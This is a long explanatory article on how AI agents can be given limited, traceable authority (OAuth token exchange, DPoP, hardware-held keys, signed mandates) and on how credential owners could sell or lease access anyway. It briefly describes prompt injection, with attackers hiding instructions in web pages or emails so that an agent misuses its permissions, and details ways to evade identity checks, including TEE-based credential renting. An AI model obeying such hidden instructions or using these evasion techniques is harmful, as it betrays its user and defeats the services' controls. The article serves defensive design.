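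A register can give an honest buyer a good reason to report a sale, though it cannot force two people to report one they want to keep secret. If Dan buys the private key but doesn't update the registration, Mara may still have a copy of the key. She could use it to move the token to another wallet, and the register would show that she was entitled to.

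## Delegating authority without handing over a key

A register can connect Mara to her agent, but the agent still has to show the trading service that she has authorised it to act. The quickest way is to copy an API key from her account page into the agent's settings. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about agents and identity, says that users commonly share their credentials with agents, and warns that API keys tend to give access to everything a service offers.

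Suppose the log shows that at 10:02 a program used Mara's key to buy $1,200 of shares. The service can identify the account the key belongs to and the internet address the order came from, but not whether the program was Mara's agent, a script she wrote herself or something on Dan's computer. If she pasted the same key into three agents, the service can't identify which of them placed the order. The log also doesn't show what she meant to allow. If she told the agent to buy only bonds, that limit is in the agent's instructions, which the service never receives.

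*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, compares sharing a credential to sharing the secret code a nightclub gives each member. If you tell Alice your code, she can impersonate you. The club can't tell the two of you apart, and you can't shut her out without changing the code. If you delegated access to her instead, the club's records would identify Alice, and you could cancel her access separately.

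### What a delegated token contains

OAuth can provide this separation. In a typical arrangement:

1. Mara signs in to an authorisation server, which issues tokens for the trading service. It shows her what the agent is asking for, and she approves trades in shares and bonds up to $5,000.
2. The agent identifies itself to the server with a credential of its own.
3. The server issues a signed token that names Mara and the agent, lists what the agent may do and where, and expires within minutes.
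4. The agent sends the token with its order.
5. The trading service checks the signature and expiry time, confirms that the token covers this order, and logs both names.

The server can also give the agent a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets the agent get new access tokens until Mara withdraws her approval. She doesn't have to sign in again every few minutes, and the agent never sees her password.

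*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* describes how a program can exchange one token for another. An agent acting for Mara sends the server a "subject token" that represents her and can add an "actor token" for itself. If the server records the delegation, the new token keeps Mara as its subject and adds an "act" (actor) entry that names the agent. Mara's own token can also contain a "may_act" entry listing who is allowed to act for her, which the server can check before issuing the new token.

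Much of this is optional. If the program leaves out the actor token, the server can only issue a token for impersonation, and the trading service will receive only Mara's name. Even when the program sends both tokens, the standard by Jones and colleagues doesn't require the server to name both parties in the new one. A company can therefore use token exchange, with short-lived tokens and careful limits, and still have logs that don't distinguish Mara from her agent. Anyone judging such a system should check an actual token for the "act" entry.

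In this arrangement, the evidence of what Mara approved comes from the authorisation server. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that she sign the approval herself. Their design has three tokens:

- A user ID token describes Mara. It comes from an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other websites, and is the same kind people already use to log in.
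- An agent ID token describes the agent and can include its known limitations.
- A delegation token, which Mara signs, authorises this agent to act for her. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with the limits, an expiry time and perhaps an address for checking whether she has cancelled it.

The agent ID matters for safety as well as tracing. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a user who can review the whole file, but the agent can't process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment. If the agent's ID had stated that limitation, the portal could have requested a human review.

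Mara would probably prefer to describe the limits in plain English. South and colleagues suggest having a language model turn her description into precise rules, which she checks and ordinary software enforces. For example, a user might let an agent edit one project's folders but give it no access to the financial ones. An attacker who later tricks the agent still can't make it open the financial folders. The weak point is the translation, because the model may get a rule slightly wrong and people are likely to miss such mistakes when the rules are long.

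The design also creates a privacy risk, since the OpenID provider could see which services each agent contacts and build a profile of its user. South and colleagues don't report any trials of their framework, so we don't yet know how often users would catch a bad rule.

### Passing on part of the authority

Agents increasingly give work to other agents, so a system must handle more than one step of delegation. Bucci and colleagues use seven requirements for sharing, which they credit to Marc Stiegler. The table applies these requirements to a pasted key and to token exchange.

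| Requirement | Pasted API key | OAuth token exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic: sharing happens without undue delay | Yes | Yes, if the server's rules allow it |
| Attenuated: the holder can share part of a permission | Rarely | Yes |
| Chained: the recipient can share it again | Yes, by copying the key, which leaves no record | Yes, and the new token can list earlier actors |
| Composable: one request can use permissions from several sources | Not usually | Not usually, since a request normally carries one access token |
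| Revocable: the holder can withdraw what they shared | Only by cutting off everyone who uses the key | Yes, though tokens already derived from it may keep working |
| Accountable: each delegation has a responsible party | No | Only if the token names the actor |
| Cross-organisation: it works between organisations that don't trust each other | Only if each issues its own key | Only where they accept the same issuer |

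Attenuation means that an agent can never pass on more authority than it has, which limits the damage when something goes wrong further down the chain. Suppose Mara's trading agent has a $5,000 limit. To let a sub-agent that specialises in bonds spend $500, the trading agent asks the authorisation server for a second token.

| Entry | Trading agent's token | Bond sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
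| Subject | Mara | Mara |
| Current actor | Trading agent | Bond sub-agent |
| Earlier actor | None | Trading agent |
| Valid at | Trading service | Trading service |
| Permitted actions | Buy and sell shares and bonds | Buy bonds |
| Spending limit | $5,000 | $500 |
| Expires | 10:15 | 10:05 |

If the sub-agent later asks for a token that allows $600, covers shares or lasts until 10:20, the server should refuse. The standard recommends restricting scope and lifetime but doesn't require every new token to be narrower than the last, so whoever runs the server has to enforce that rule. Token exchange also has no standard entry for a spending limit. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a token carry such detailed permissions.

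Jones and colleagues let a server record earlier actors by nesting one "act" entry inside another, with the current actor on the outside and the earliest at the centre. But they describe prior actors as "informational only", and a service must not use them to decide whether to allow a request. An investigator can see from the bond sub-agent's token that the trading agent passed on the authority. But if the trading service has banned that trading agent for manipulating prices, it can't refuse the order because of the nested entry. The authorisation server has to apply the ban earlier, by declining to issue the sub-agent's token.

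Cancelling a token may not cancel the tokens obtained from it either. The standard treats each exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Mara cancels the trading agent's token at 10:01, the bond sub-agent's token may still work until 10:05 unless the system's designers have added a way to pass on the cancellation. The simplest protection is to give tokens short lifetimes.

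Mara doesn't have to know everyone in a long chain. In the scheme that Bucci and colleagues describe, each participant holds the next one responsible. When Dave misuses the file, Alice goes to Bob, Bob goes to Carol, and Carol goes to Dave. This works among people, who can lose a job or a friend. Bucci and colleagues concede that it loses most of its value with agents, because nobody can punish an agent that exists for a few seconds. The record should therefore name the person or company behind each agent. If another firm runs the bond sub-agent, the "act" entry can identify that firm too.

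Bucci and colleagues think that forbidding agents to delegate their authority makes systems less secure, because an agent can easily get around the ban by sharing its secret with a helper or forwarding the helper's requests as its own. Either way, the log no longer shows who did what. They would let people state a preference against further delegation but leave it possible. They also describe an experimental system that warned employees when sharing a file would break company policy but let them give a reason and go ahead, so they didn't need to lend a password instead.

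That argument is persuasive for people trying to get legitimate work done. It applies less well to Dan, who can't pass the trading service's check and would rather pay Mara for access that doesn't show his name.

### Adding up the limits

When the permission is to spend money, checking that each token is narrower than the one above it doesn't limit total spending. If the trading agent's token allows $5,000 and it delegates $500 to each of twelve sub-agents, every token passes the check, but the sub-agents can together spend $6,000. Even with one sub-agent, Mara could lose $5,500, because the trading agent can still spend its full $5,000.

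The limit on each agent must therefore cover its own spending and that of every agent below it. If an agent with limit *L* has spent *s* itself, its total *T* is *s* plus the totals of its direct sub-agents, and the system must keep *T* ≤ *L* for every agent in the chain. When the bond sub-agent spends $300, that amount counts against both its own $500 limit and the trading agent's $5,000 limit.

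The authorisation server could divide the money in advance, cutting the trading agent's limit to $4,500 when it gives $500 to the sub-agent. Services could then check each token without consulting anyone else. But the $500 sits idle if the sub-agent doesn't need it, and the server must also cancel the trading agent's old token, which still allows $5,000. A shared ledger is more flexible because every agent draws on the same $5,000, and a service checks the ledger before it accepts an order. But all the services where Mara's agents spend money must use the same ledger, which is hard to arrange among competing companies.

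The draft standards offer designers little help with this. An August proposal by Kumar (2026) for delegating authority to agents through OAuth includes attenuation but leaves out payments and budget ledgers. He considers these useful but thinks they need separate specifications and security analysis.

### Signed mandates and reserved money

A token that allows $500 of purchases doesn't show that Mara wanted any particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to provide that evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. In the version Google launched in September 2025, a buyer who was present signed a mandate for the exact basket and price. A buyer who wanted the agent to shop alone signed one in advance that set out what the agent could buy and on what conditions.

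The two kinds of mandate give an investigator different evidence. If Mara signs for a particular $180 train ticket, the mandate shows that her key approved that ticket. If she signs for "a train to Edinburgh, up to $200", the mandate shows only that the agent stayed within her conditions, and she can still say she would never have chosen a train at five in the morning.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) explains that AP2 uses a hash to tie each mandate to the contents of the transaction, so changing the price or the goods afterwards breaks the match. AP2 also ties the mandate to a key and returns a receipt. The paper notes that other researchers have proposed additions to AP2 to stop someone from reusing an authorisation, or using it in a different context, when many requests arrive at once.

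Blackburn and colleagues are executives of ChainIT, which sells an alternative called the Authority Protocol. Their main addition is to set the money aside before anyone can spend it. In their example, a company lets a purchasing agent pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. To pay a $3,800 invoice, the agent submits the full details, including the payee and the destination account, and the system computes a hash of them. The system checks the request against the company's rules and reserves $3,800. Only after reserving the money, it issues a single-use credential that is valid only for that payment and expires within seconds or minutes. The software that connects to the bank computes the hash again from the actual payment instruction and blocks the payment if any detail has changed.

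The reservation prevents simultaneous requests from exceeding the agent's limit. Suppose the agent has $5,000 left for the month and makes two $4,000 requests at the same moment. If the system only checked the balance, it would find $5,000 for each request, approve both, and let the agent overspend by $3,000. Instead, the ledger handles the requests one after the other, reserving $4,000 for the first and turning down the second. The same method could keep Mara's sub-agents within their combined limit. If a bank fails to reply, the payment may still have gone through, so the system must find out what happened before it tries again.

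Payments above the agent's $5,000 limit need human approval. If the agent proposes to pay $50,000 to a new supplier, the finance director and a second approver must each approve the hash of that exact payment. Changing the account number changes the hash, so a fraudster who swaps it needs two new approvals. These approvals don't raise the agent's own limit.

*Provable Authority* describes a design but reports no results from using it. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that existing payment systems don't generally accept such credentials, so each system needs an adapter. The reservation also can't protect money that the agent spends by some other route. For example, if Mara has pasted her card number into the agent's instructions, purchases the agent makes with that number won't appear in any ledger.

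### Where the standards stand

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for comments on a possible project about agents. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session. NIST plans to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorise agents. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments, but NIST has not yet published a draft description of the project. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI.) In the meantime, NIST advises using existing standards properly, with separate identities for agents and short-lived, narrow tokens.

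The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has many drafts but little agreement. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, also favour existing standards over a new protocol. By September, WIMSE, an IETF group that deals with software identity, had adopted their draft as a basis for its own work. At a June meeting, one participant who backed the work said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and that it was unclear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fitted together, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

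Chains of agents are the least settled part. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that token exchange permits a list of earlier actors but lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and checking it, so two companies could both follow the standard and still be unable to rely on each other's chains. The paper proposes six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain a service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that different kinds of token also describe the actor inconsistently.

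The difficulty grows when the agents belong to different organisations. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing methods were meant for a single organisation's systems and a small number of steps. Transaction Tokens, described in another draft, carry the user's identity and permissions from one program to the next, but only within what IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* calls a trusted domain. They could suit a bank's internal systems but wouldn't help much if Mara's agent hired a stranger's agent.

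Most of these are proposals, which anyone can submit, and many will never become standards. Notes from a June meeting of the IETF's OAuth group mention several proposals for agent identity that share the acronym AIP, and include the question of whether WIMSE's identities could be used instead. Forkast reported that participants at a July session favoured creating a new group for communication between agents by 154 to 51, then rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. For now, a company can use published standards to build sound delegation among its own agents, but to accept delegation chains from other companies, it will have to agree the details with each of them.

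### Who is giving the orders

Even if all of this works, Dan can still pay Mara to type his orders into her agent. The chain would prove that she authorised the agent, but not that the orders came from him.

Bucci and colleagues recognise that the person behind the instructions matters most. If a driver runs into the back of your car at a traffic light, they write, you don't care about the other car's serial number. They want to keep the identity of whoever gave the agent its task out of the agent's reach, so that the agent can't lose or forge it. This would help when several employees share an agent and each logs in separately. But the system can record only the account that submitted the instructions, so if Mara submits Dan's instructions from her account, the record will name Mara.

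The orders can also come from someone Mara has never heard of. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its legitimate permissions for the wrong person. In the classic case, a user asks a shared program to save its output under the name of the billing log. The user isn't allowed to change that log, but the program is, so it overwrites the log. An attacker can trick an agent that reads web pages and emails in the same way, by hiding instructions in the text. Attenuation limits the loss to what the agent's token allows, but the token can't show that the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

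The service could ask Mara to approve every order. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, and compares this to attackers sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Asking for approval only for rare and expensive actions would avoid most of this careless clicking and might well catch a mistaken or hijacked agent, but it would not stop Dan's orders, because Mara is being paid to approve them.

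Delegation does make Dan's arrangement less convenient. Under the old system, Mara could send him an API key once and do nothing more. A copied access token stops working at 10:15, so she must either keep passing on his orders or give him something that lasts longer, such as the refresh token or her login.

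## Making a credential hard to pass on

Short-lived tokens inconvenience Dan, but Mara can still send him new ones. Non-transferable credentials are meant to make passing them on impossible, useless or harmful to the holder. Designers have tied them to a secret key, a piece of hardware, the holder's body, the holder's other secrets or a digital wallet. Most of these methods work better against a thief than against a holder who shares the credential willingly.

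### Proving possession of a key

A bearer token travels with every request, so anyone who sees a request can copy it. With proof of possession, the token works only for someone who can also sign with a private key that the sender never transmits. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a method for OAuth tokens:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and a signature made with the private one.
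2. The authorisation server issues a token tied to that public key.
3. For each request, the software signs a fresh proof containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The trading service checks that the right key signed the proof, and that the proof is recent and matches the request.

If Dan finds Mara's token in a log file, he can't use it, because he can't sign the proofs. An old proof won't help him for long, since services should accept each one for only seconds or minutes. However, the proof doesn't cover the message body, so it shows that the key's holder sent a request to the page for placing orders, but not that the order was for $1,200 of shares. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect those details.

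Fett and colleagues also consider a dishonest user. A bank employee could sign a batch of future-dated proofs on a bank computer, then use them on another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value the service has recently supplied, so nobody can sign in advance. Such a proof shows that someone is using the key now, but not where the key is or who has it. If Mara's software keeps the private key in an ordinary file, she can send Dan the file along with the token, and he will pass every check.

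### Keys that stay in the hardware

Many computers and phones contain a secure chip that can create a private key and sign with it but does not export it. Passkeys, which replace passwords, often use such chips. But each login requires a person to do something, such as touch a sensor, so an agent can't use a passkey by itself. *Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026, adapts the idea to agents. It was partly a response to incidents such as a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of a software package called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets.

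The design places a separate program, the authenticator, between the agent and the services it uses. The agent never handles a key, because text that it reads could trick it into giving the key away. Registration works as follows:

1. The authenticator creates a key in secure hardware for one agent and one service. It also produces evidence of how well the hardware protects the key.
2. Mara reads a plain-language mandate that lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need her approval and when the mandate expires. She signs it with her own passkey.
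3. The service checks the evidence and her signature, then stores the agent's public key under her account as a credential that it can cancel separately.

The authenticator then signs routine requests that fall within the mandate. For riskier requests, it sends a summary to Mara's phone, and her approval covers only that action. The service uses DPoP to issue a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key. Each signature also contains a counter that must increase every time. If someone copied the key, the service would probably soon receive a counter that hadn't increased, and it would revoke the credential.

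Services can set rules according to how well the key is protected. The table lists the design's four assurance levels and shows what each would mean for an owner who wants to share a key.

| Level | Where the key is | Could the owner share it? |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software | Yes, by copying it |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store, without separate hardware, or a cloud service's identity system | Possibly |
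| AL2 | A secure chip, on a machine whose other software is not isolated | Not by copying it, but an administrator could let other programs use it |
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose code and secrets even the machine's owner cannot read or alter | Not by copying it, and the service can learn which software is using it |

*Agent Authenticator* describes a design that nobody has fully built, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how carefully people read the approval requests. The design also has a weakness that matters for leases on laptops, which would typically reach AL2, because most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the chip for a signature. The authenticator tries to sign only for programs it launched, but an administrator can defeat that check. The threat model doesn't cover a hostile administrator or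 a person who knowingly approves harmful actions.

On her own laptop, Mara could be both. She could let Dan's program request signatures over the internet or give him remote access to the whole machine, as the hosts of laptop farms did for North Korean workers, and the key would never leave the chip. She would tap "approve" on her phone when an order needed approval. These exclusions are reasonable in a system meant to stop malware and hidden instructions, but they also exclude the two people in a lease.

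A cloud service can narrow the gap because Mara doesn't control the hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that cloud platforms tie credentials to trusted environments so that a compromised credential won't work elsewhere. In the cloud version of *Agent Authenticator*, only software that matches an approved measurement can access the key. Dan's program wouldn't match, but Mara could still pass his orders to the approved program. Key encumbrance tries to restrict her further by using a TEE to enforce rules against the key's owner.

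Hardware also breaks and gets lost, so owners need a way to replace it. In *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, a review of the field, Slamanig (2025) argues that practical systems must allow for recovery, perhaps through backups or by spreading a credential across several devices. Any recovery method could also help a seller. If Mara can register a replacement laptop by signing a new mandate, she can register Dan's laptop the same way.

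### A face check at each use

Slamanig points out that even perfect hardware doesn't stop someone from lending the device to a friend. Biometric checks try to establish that the right person is using it. One proposal is a hardware token that displays the holder's photo, so a guard can compare it with the person at the door. Another stores a face template in the credential. Slamanig considers this best suited to controlling access to buildings, because a remote service would need further reasons to trust the result.

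*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tries to provide those reasons with certified cameras. A person enrols at a supervised station, which captures their face and has it compared with the faces already enrolled. When they use the credential, the service sends a fresh challenge, and a certified camera takes a new image and signs a record linking it to the challenge. The person's phone then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the new face is close enough to the enrolled one. Generating the proof took about two seconds in the prototype. The camera supplies the evidence of a live image that *Binding Agent ID* lacks.

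The duplicate check at enrolment is less reliable. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a database of faces, people who had deliberately changed their appearance got past it in 1.8% of attempts. Someone who got past it could hold two credentials, lend one, and keep the other in case the service banned the first. Supervised enrolment helps because staff can limit how often someone tries.

A face check at every use is a strong barrier to a thief, or to a buyer who expects no further contact with the seller. It does little to stop an owner from leasing the credential, as the delivery companies' selfie checks showed.

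### Making the lender pay

Other designs let the holder share a credential but make sharing dangerous. Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues, in *Pseudonym Systems*, give the example of someone who buys an online subscription and shares it with all their friends. In their system, sharing a credential also reveals the holder's master secret, which might be the key they use to sign legal and financial documents. They acknowledge that this can't stop someone willing to hand over the master secret. The system also requires an authority to check that each new user has a master secret worth protecting.

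In 2001 Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, described two ways to achieve this. One uses a valuable secret from outside the system:

1. When Mara joins, she encrypts the key to her bank account so that her master secret can unlock it.
2. She proves to the system's central authority that the encrypted file contains the right key, without revealing the key.
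3. The authority publishes the file.
4. If Mara later gives Dan her master secret so that he can use one credential, he can download the file, unlock it and take her money.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya note that such a valuable key does not always exist. Their alternative is all-or-nothing sharing, in which lending one credential means lending them all. Each organisation that gives Mara a credential publishes an encrypted file containing the secrets that, along with her master secret, are needed to use it. Her master secret decrypts all these files, so if she lends Dan her trading credential, he can also use the one from her pharmacy. The two methods can be combined.

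All-or-nothing sharing requires Mara's secrets to encrypt one another in a circle, which ordinary definitions of secure encryption don't cover. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya therefore devised a new kind of encryption and proved it secure under an idealised assumption about hash functions. It also made joining an organisation slower. Each side had to do about 200 demanding calculations to join, compared with about 22 to show a credential in the basic system. More than two decades later, Slamanig says making people share a valuable secret still seems hard to implement in practice.

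They also adapted the idea to catch people who use a single-use credential twice. Each time Mara shows the credential, the service picks a random number *c*, and she must answer with *r* = *cx* + *s*, where *x* is her master secret and *s* is a secret tied to that credential. One answer doesn't reveal *x*, but if she gives copies to Dan and another tenant and both use them, anyone who sees the two answers can calculate *x* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/(*c*₁ − *c*₂). Her secret stays safe if she lends the credential to one person who uses it once. An honest person's secret could also be exposed if their agent crashed and tried the same credential again.

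These designs deter only people who have something to lose. Someone recruited to obtain one credential and sell it may have no valuable outside key and no other credentials. The designs also assume that Mara distrusts the borrower, which may be true of Dan but not of her brother. They make theft more serious, because whoever steals the master secret gets everything attached to it. Mara can also avoid the penalty by keeping the secret and answering the service's challenges for Dan.

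### Tokens that software refuses to transfer

Some developers want to register agents using "soulbound" tokens, which became widely known through *Decentralized Society* (Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin, 2022). The paper proposed that people hold records of their credentials, commitments and affiliations as blockchain tokens that cannot be transferred. The tokens belong to digital wallets called "Souls" (Barrett, 2022, *Your whole identity could soon live in ‘Soulbound tokens’ on web3*).

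The program that manages the tokens can block every transfer to another wallet, which rules out an ordinary sale on a marketplace. But the owner can still hand over the wallet's private key without moving the token, as with RNWY's soulbound token.

Putting many tokens in one wallet makes the wallet harder to sell, because selling one credential means handing over all of them. *Decentralized Society* also suggests "community wallet recovery", in which people connected to the owner can help them regain access. That could discourage buyers, because a seller might later ask friends to help take the wallet back. A new wallet made for a single agent would have neither protection, because it would hold little else of value and the owner would have no long-standing relationships attached to it.

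### Why agents are a harder case

People use agents so that they don't have to be present. If Mara's agent trades overnight, the service can't check her face at every step without waking her. It can check her face when she registers the agent, at regular intervals and before unusually large orders. The next check might stop a thief, but someone renting the credential could ask Mara to complete it. If the service required one selfie a day, Dan's $150 a month would pay her about $5 for each one.

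Agents also need limited authority in case they misbehave, but those limits weaken the penalty for sharing a credential. Mara's bond sub-agent has a token that can only be used to spend $500. If she gives the token to Dan, she risks at most $500, and he learns nothing about her bank account. The service could restore the penalty by making the token reveal her master secret, but then anyone who hijacked the sub-agent would learn it too.

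Secure hardware similarly conflicts with all-or-nothing sharing, which deters Mara from passing on her credential because Dan would learn her master secret. If a chip holds that secret and outputs only signatures, Dan can use her credential through the chip without learning anything that would let him empty her account.

### Delegating to yourself but not to others

Cryptographers identified much of this conflict long before AI agents. In *Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation* (1998), Goldreich, Pfitzmann and Rivest considered a traveller who doesn't want to keep their main key on a laptop that might be stolen. The traveller can take a temporary key with fewer rights instead. But if that key gives access only to a subscription, the traveller can give it to a friend at no further risk. The three researchers asked how people could delegate such rights to themselves but not to others.

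A stolen key and a lent key contain the same information, so examining a key can't show whether it was stolen or lent. Goldreich and colleagues therefore distinguish theft from sharing by how many temporary keys another person obtains. A few reveal little or nothing about the main key, but many reveal it completely.

One version works like this. Mara's main secret key is a number *s*. She chooses a threshold *t* and a random polynomial whose constant term is *s*:

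*p*(*x*) = *s* + *c*₁*x* + … + *c*ₜ₋₁*x*ᵗ⁻¹

The temporary key for day *d* comes with the value *p*(*d*), which the user needs to prove that the key is valid. Any *t* of these values determine the polynomial, so anyone who has them can calculate *p*(0), which is *s*. Having fewer than *t* values reveals nothing more about *s*.

If the threshold is two, the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose *s* is 7 and *c*₁ is 5. The value is 12 on day 1 and 17 on day 2, and someone with both can see that it rises by 5 a day and work back to 7. Someone with only the 12 can't tell how steep the line is. (The real scheme uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, so a single value gives no hint at all.)

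The service must check the day's value without learning it, because otherwise it could collect enough values to calculate *s*. Mara's public key is *g*ˢ, for a publicly known number *g*, and when she registers she also publishes *g* raised to the power of each of the other coefficients. The service can use these to calculate *g* to the power *p*(*d*). It then asks for a zero-knowledge proof that the user knows *p*(*d*). The service must supply the date, because a borrower would otherwise choose a day their key was valid for.

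The authority that registers users' main keys chooses the threshold. Users want it high so that theft is less dangerous, but a high threshold also leads people to share more, which services want to limit.

This adapts naturally to an agent. Each morning, Mara's home computer could send her agent that day's key, and the agent could trade without her. If it takes ten daily keys to work out her main key, a thief who copied three could use them on their days but could not find the main key. If she sent Dan a key each day, by the tenth day he could work out her main key and sign as her wherever it was valid. That would deter her from sharing keys more than an ordinary delegated token would, even if each day's key let him spend only $50.

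However, agents make it much harder to choose a threshold. An intruder who stays on Mara's server for ten days before she notices will reach a threshold of ten, though she has lent nothing. If she runs 20 agents with different limits, a single break-in could expose 20 values, because this scheme needs a separate value for each set of limits. A threshold of 30 would protect her against that break-in, but it would also let her lend Dan 29 daily keys without revealing the main one. She could get around a threshold of ten by renting to several people for nine days each, and none of them could find her main key unless they compared what they had received.

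The scheme also needs a main key that matters to Mara, because she would have little to lose if she had created it just for the agent. It penalises only handing over keys, so she can keep each day's key on her own computer and let Dan send instructions to the agent without revealing any value of *p* to him.

Goldreich and colleagues mention a legal alternative, in which an authority punishes people whose temporary keys are found in someone else's possession and perhaps rewards those who report them. A court could consider the circumstances, so it might excuse Mara if an intruder had stolen 20 keys at once. They acknowledge that this would take much more work than a cryptographic penalty. Legal punishment would also require evidence that keys had changed hands, which a tenant who only sends instructions would never provide.

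### Comparing the techniques

The table assumes that the owner cooperates with a sale or lease but not with a theft.

| Technique | Theft | Sale | Lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of possession | Stops someone who copies only the token | Little effect, because the seller can include the private key | Little effect, because the owner can share the key or sign for the tenant |
| Key kept in hardware | Stops copying, but malware may still be able to use the key in place | Forces the seller to hand over the device or register the buyer's | Little effect if the owner keeps the device running and gives the tenant access |
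| Biometric check at use | Strong if the service can trust the camera | Strong if checks continue and the seller won't return for them | Weak, because the owner can pass each check |
| Self-punishing sharing | Can make theft worse by exposing other secrets | Deters sellers who have something valuable attached | Deters handing over the secret, but not using it for the tenant |
| Soulbound token | No protection if the thief has the wallet's key | Blocks a recorded transfer, but not a sale of the wallet's key | No effect |

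*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that no type of credential is sufficient alone. Combining them works well against theft. A service could require the agent to prove possession of a key held in secure hardware, and require the owner to approve each expensive action on their phone. A thief would then need continuing access to the agent's machine, and could still take only the actions that the mandate allows without approval.

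For sales, the most useful addition is a face check at unpredictable times, because the seller has to remain available to pass it. This may turn some sales into leases, since the buyer has to keep paying the seller to appear every few weeks. Mara and Dan already have such an arrangement, and none of the five techniques prevents it if Mara keeps the credential and uses it on Dan's behalf.

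## When the owner agrees to rent the credential out

A lease needs two people to cooperate for weeks or months, and neither can easily go to court if the other cheats. Their distrust may protect services as much as any technical check does. But cryptographers have shown how Mara and Dan could cooperate without trusting each other. They could also use an AI agent, which is simpler and lets Mara keep control of the credential throughout.

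### Handing over the key

Suppose Mara sends Dan a copy of her agent's private key. He could use up the $5,000 limit on the first day, break market rules in her name, or keep using the key after he stops paying. She could take the first month's rent and then cancel the key, also rent it to other people, or withdraw money Dan has put into her account.

*TEEvil* (Puddu, Lain et al., 2019) calls this arrangement an "identity lease". The paper argues that nobody has a reason to join a rental market unless it guarantees that owners get paid and renters get what they paid for. It also notes that no protocol can guarantee this without a trusted third party. The first claim is too strong, since couriers rented accounts for years from brokers who could cut them off at will. But distrust does limit what people will rent out. Mara, for example, might rent out an account with a $5,000 limit but not one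 that holds her savings.

### Rules that bind both sides

Key encumbrance replaces the trusted third party with a program inside a TEE. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there. Mara and Dan can both read the program's published code, check the attestation and rely on the program to run as written.

The system that Puddu and colleagues designed rents out ordinary online accounts in this way:

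1. The owner checks the attestation, gives the program a password and sets limits, such as allowing "likes" but not posts.
2. The renter specifies the actions they want and pays in advance, with an extra deposit, using a cryptocurrency that conceals who paid whom.
3. The program logs in through the owner's own phone or computer, so the service sees a connection from the usual device.
4. When the service confirms the action, the program pays the owner and returns part of the deposit. If the owner could undo the action, the program can wait and check before paying.

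A renter who blocks the confirmation loses part of the deposit, and an owner who blocks it doesn't get paid. Puddu and colleagues built a prototype that sold upvotes on Reddit and tested it with four accounts they had created. An upvote took 4.3 seconds on average, compared with 3.9 seconds without the TEE. They estimated that 25 copies of the program could deliver 1,000 upvotes in about 160 seconds.

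The owner still knows the password, so the system suits selling single actions better than renting out an account for a month. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for blockchain wallets with a program that creates the private key inside the TEE, so the owner never sees it and can't keep a copy. When someone requests a signature, the program signs or refuses according to a rule based on who is asking, what message they want signed and the current state, such as the date or the amount already spent.

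The table applies such a rule to Mara's agent, with a lease that lets Dan spend up to $1,000.

| Who asks | What they want signed | State | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | An order for $400 of shares | Lease running, nothing spent | Signs |
| Dan | An order for $700 of shares | Lease running, $400 spent | Refuses |
| Dan | A withdrawal of Mara's savings | Lease running | Refuses |
| Mara | An order for $100 of shares | Lease running | Refuses |
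| Mara | An order for $100 of shares | Lease over | Signs |

The two refusals that protect Mara are familiar from any spending limit, but the fourth row is new. Mara can't interfere during the lease, because she can use the key only through the same program as Dan.

Austgen and colleagues built a working wallet on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain whose computers run programs inside TEEs. They list many assets whose rules assume that one person controls each key:

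- Soulbound tokens, which stay in the same wallet while somebody else uses them.
- Locked tokens, which the owner may not sell before a certain date. The owner can sell control of the wallet's future actions instead.
- Airdrops and loyalty points, which projects give to particular users in the hope of rewarding them personally.
- Votes in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online group whose members vote with tokens on matters such as how to spend its money.
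- Quadratic voting, in which *n* votes cost one person *n*² credits. Ten votes from one account cost 100 credits, but one vote from each of ten rented accounts costs ten in total.

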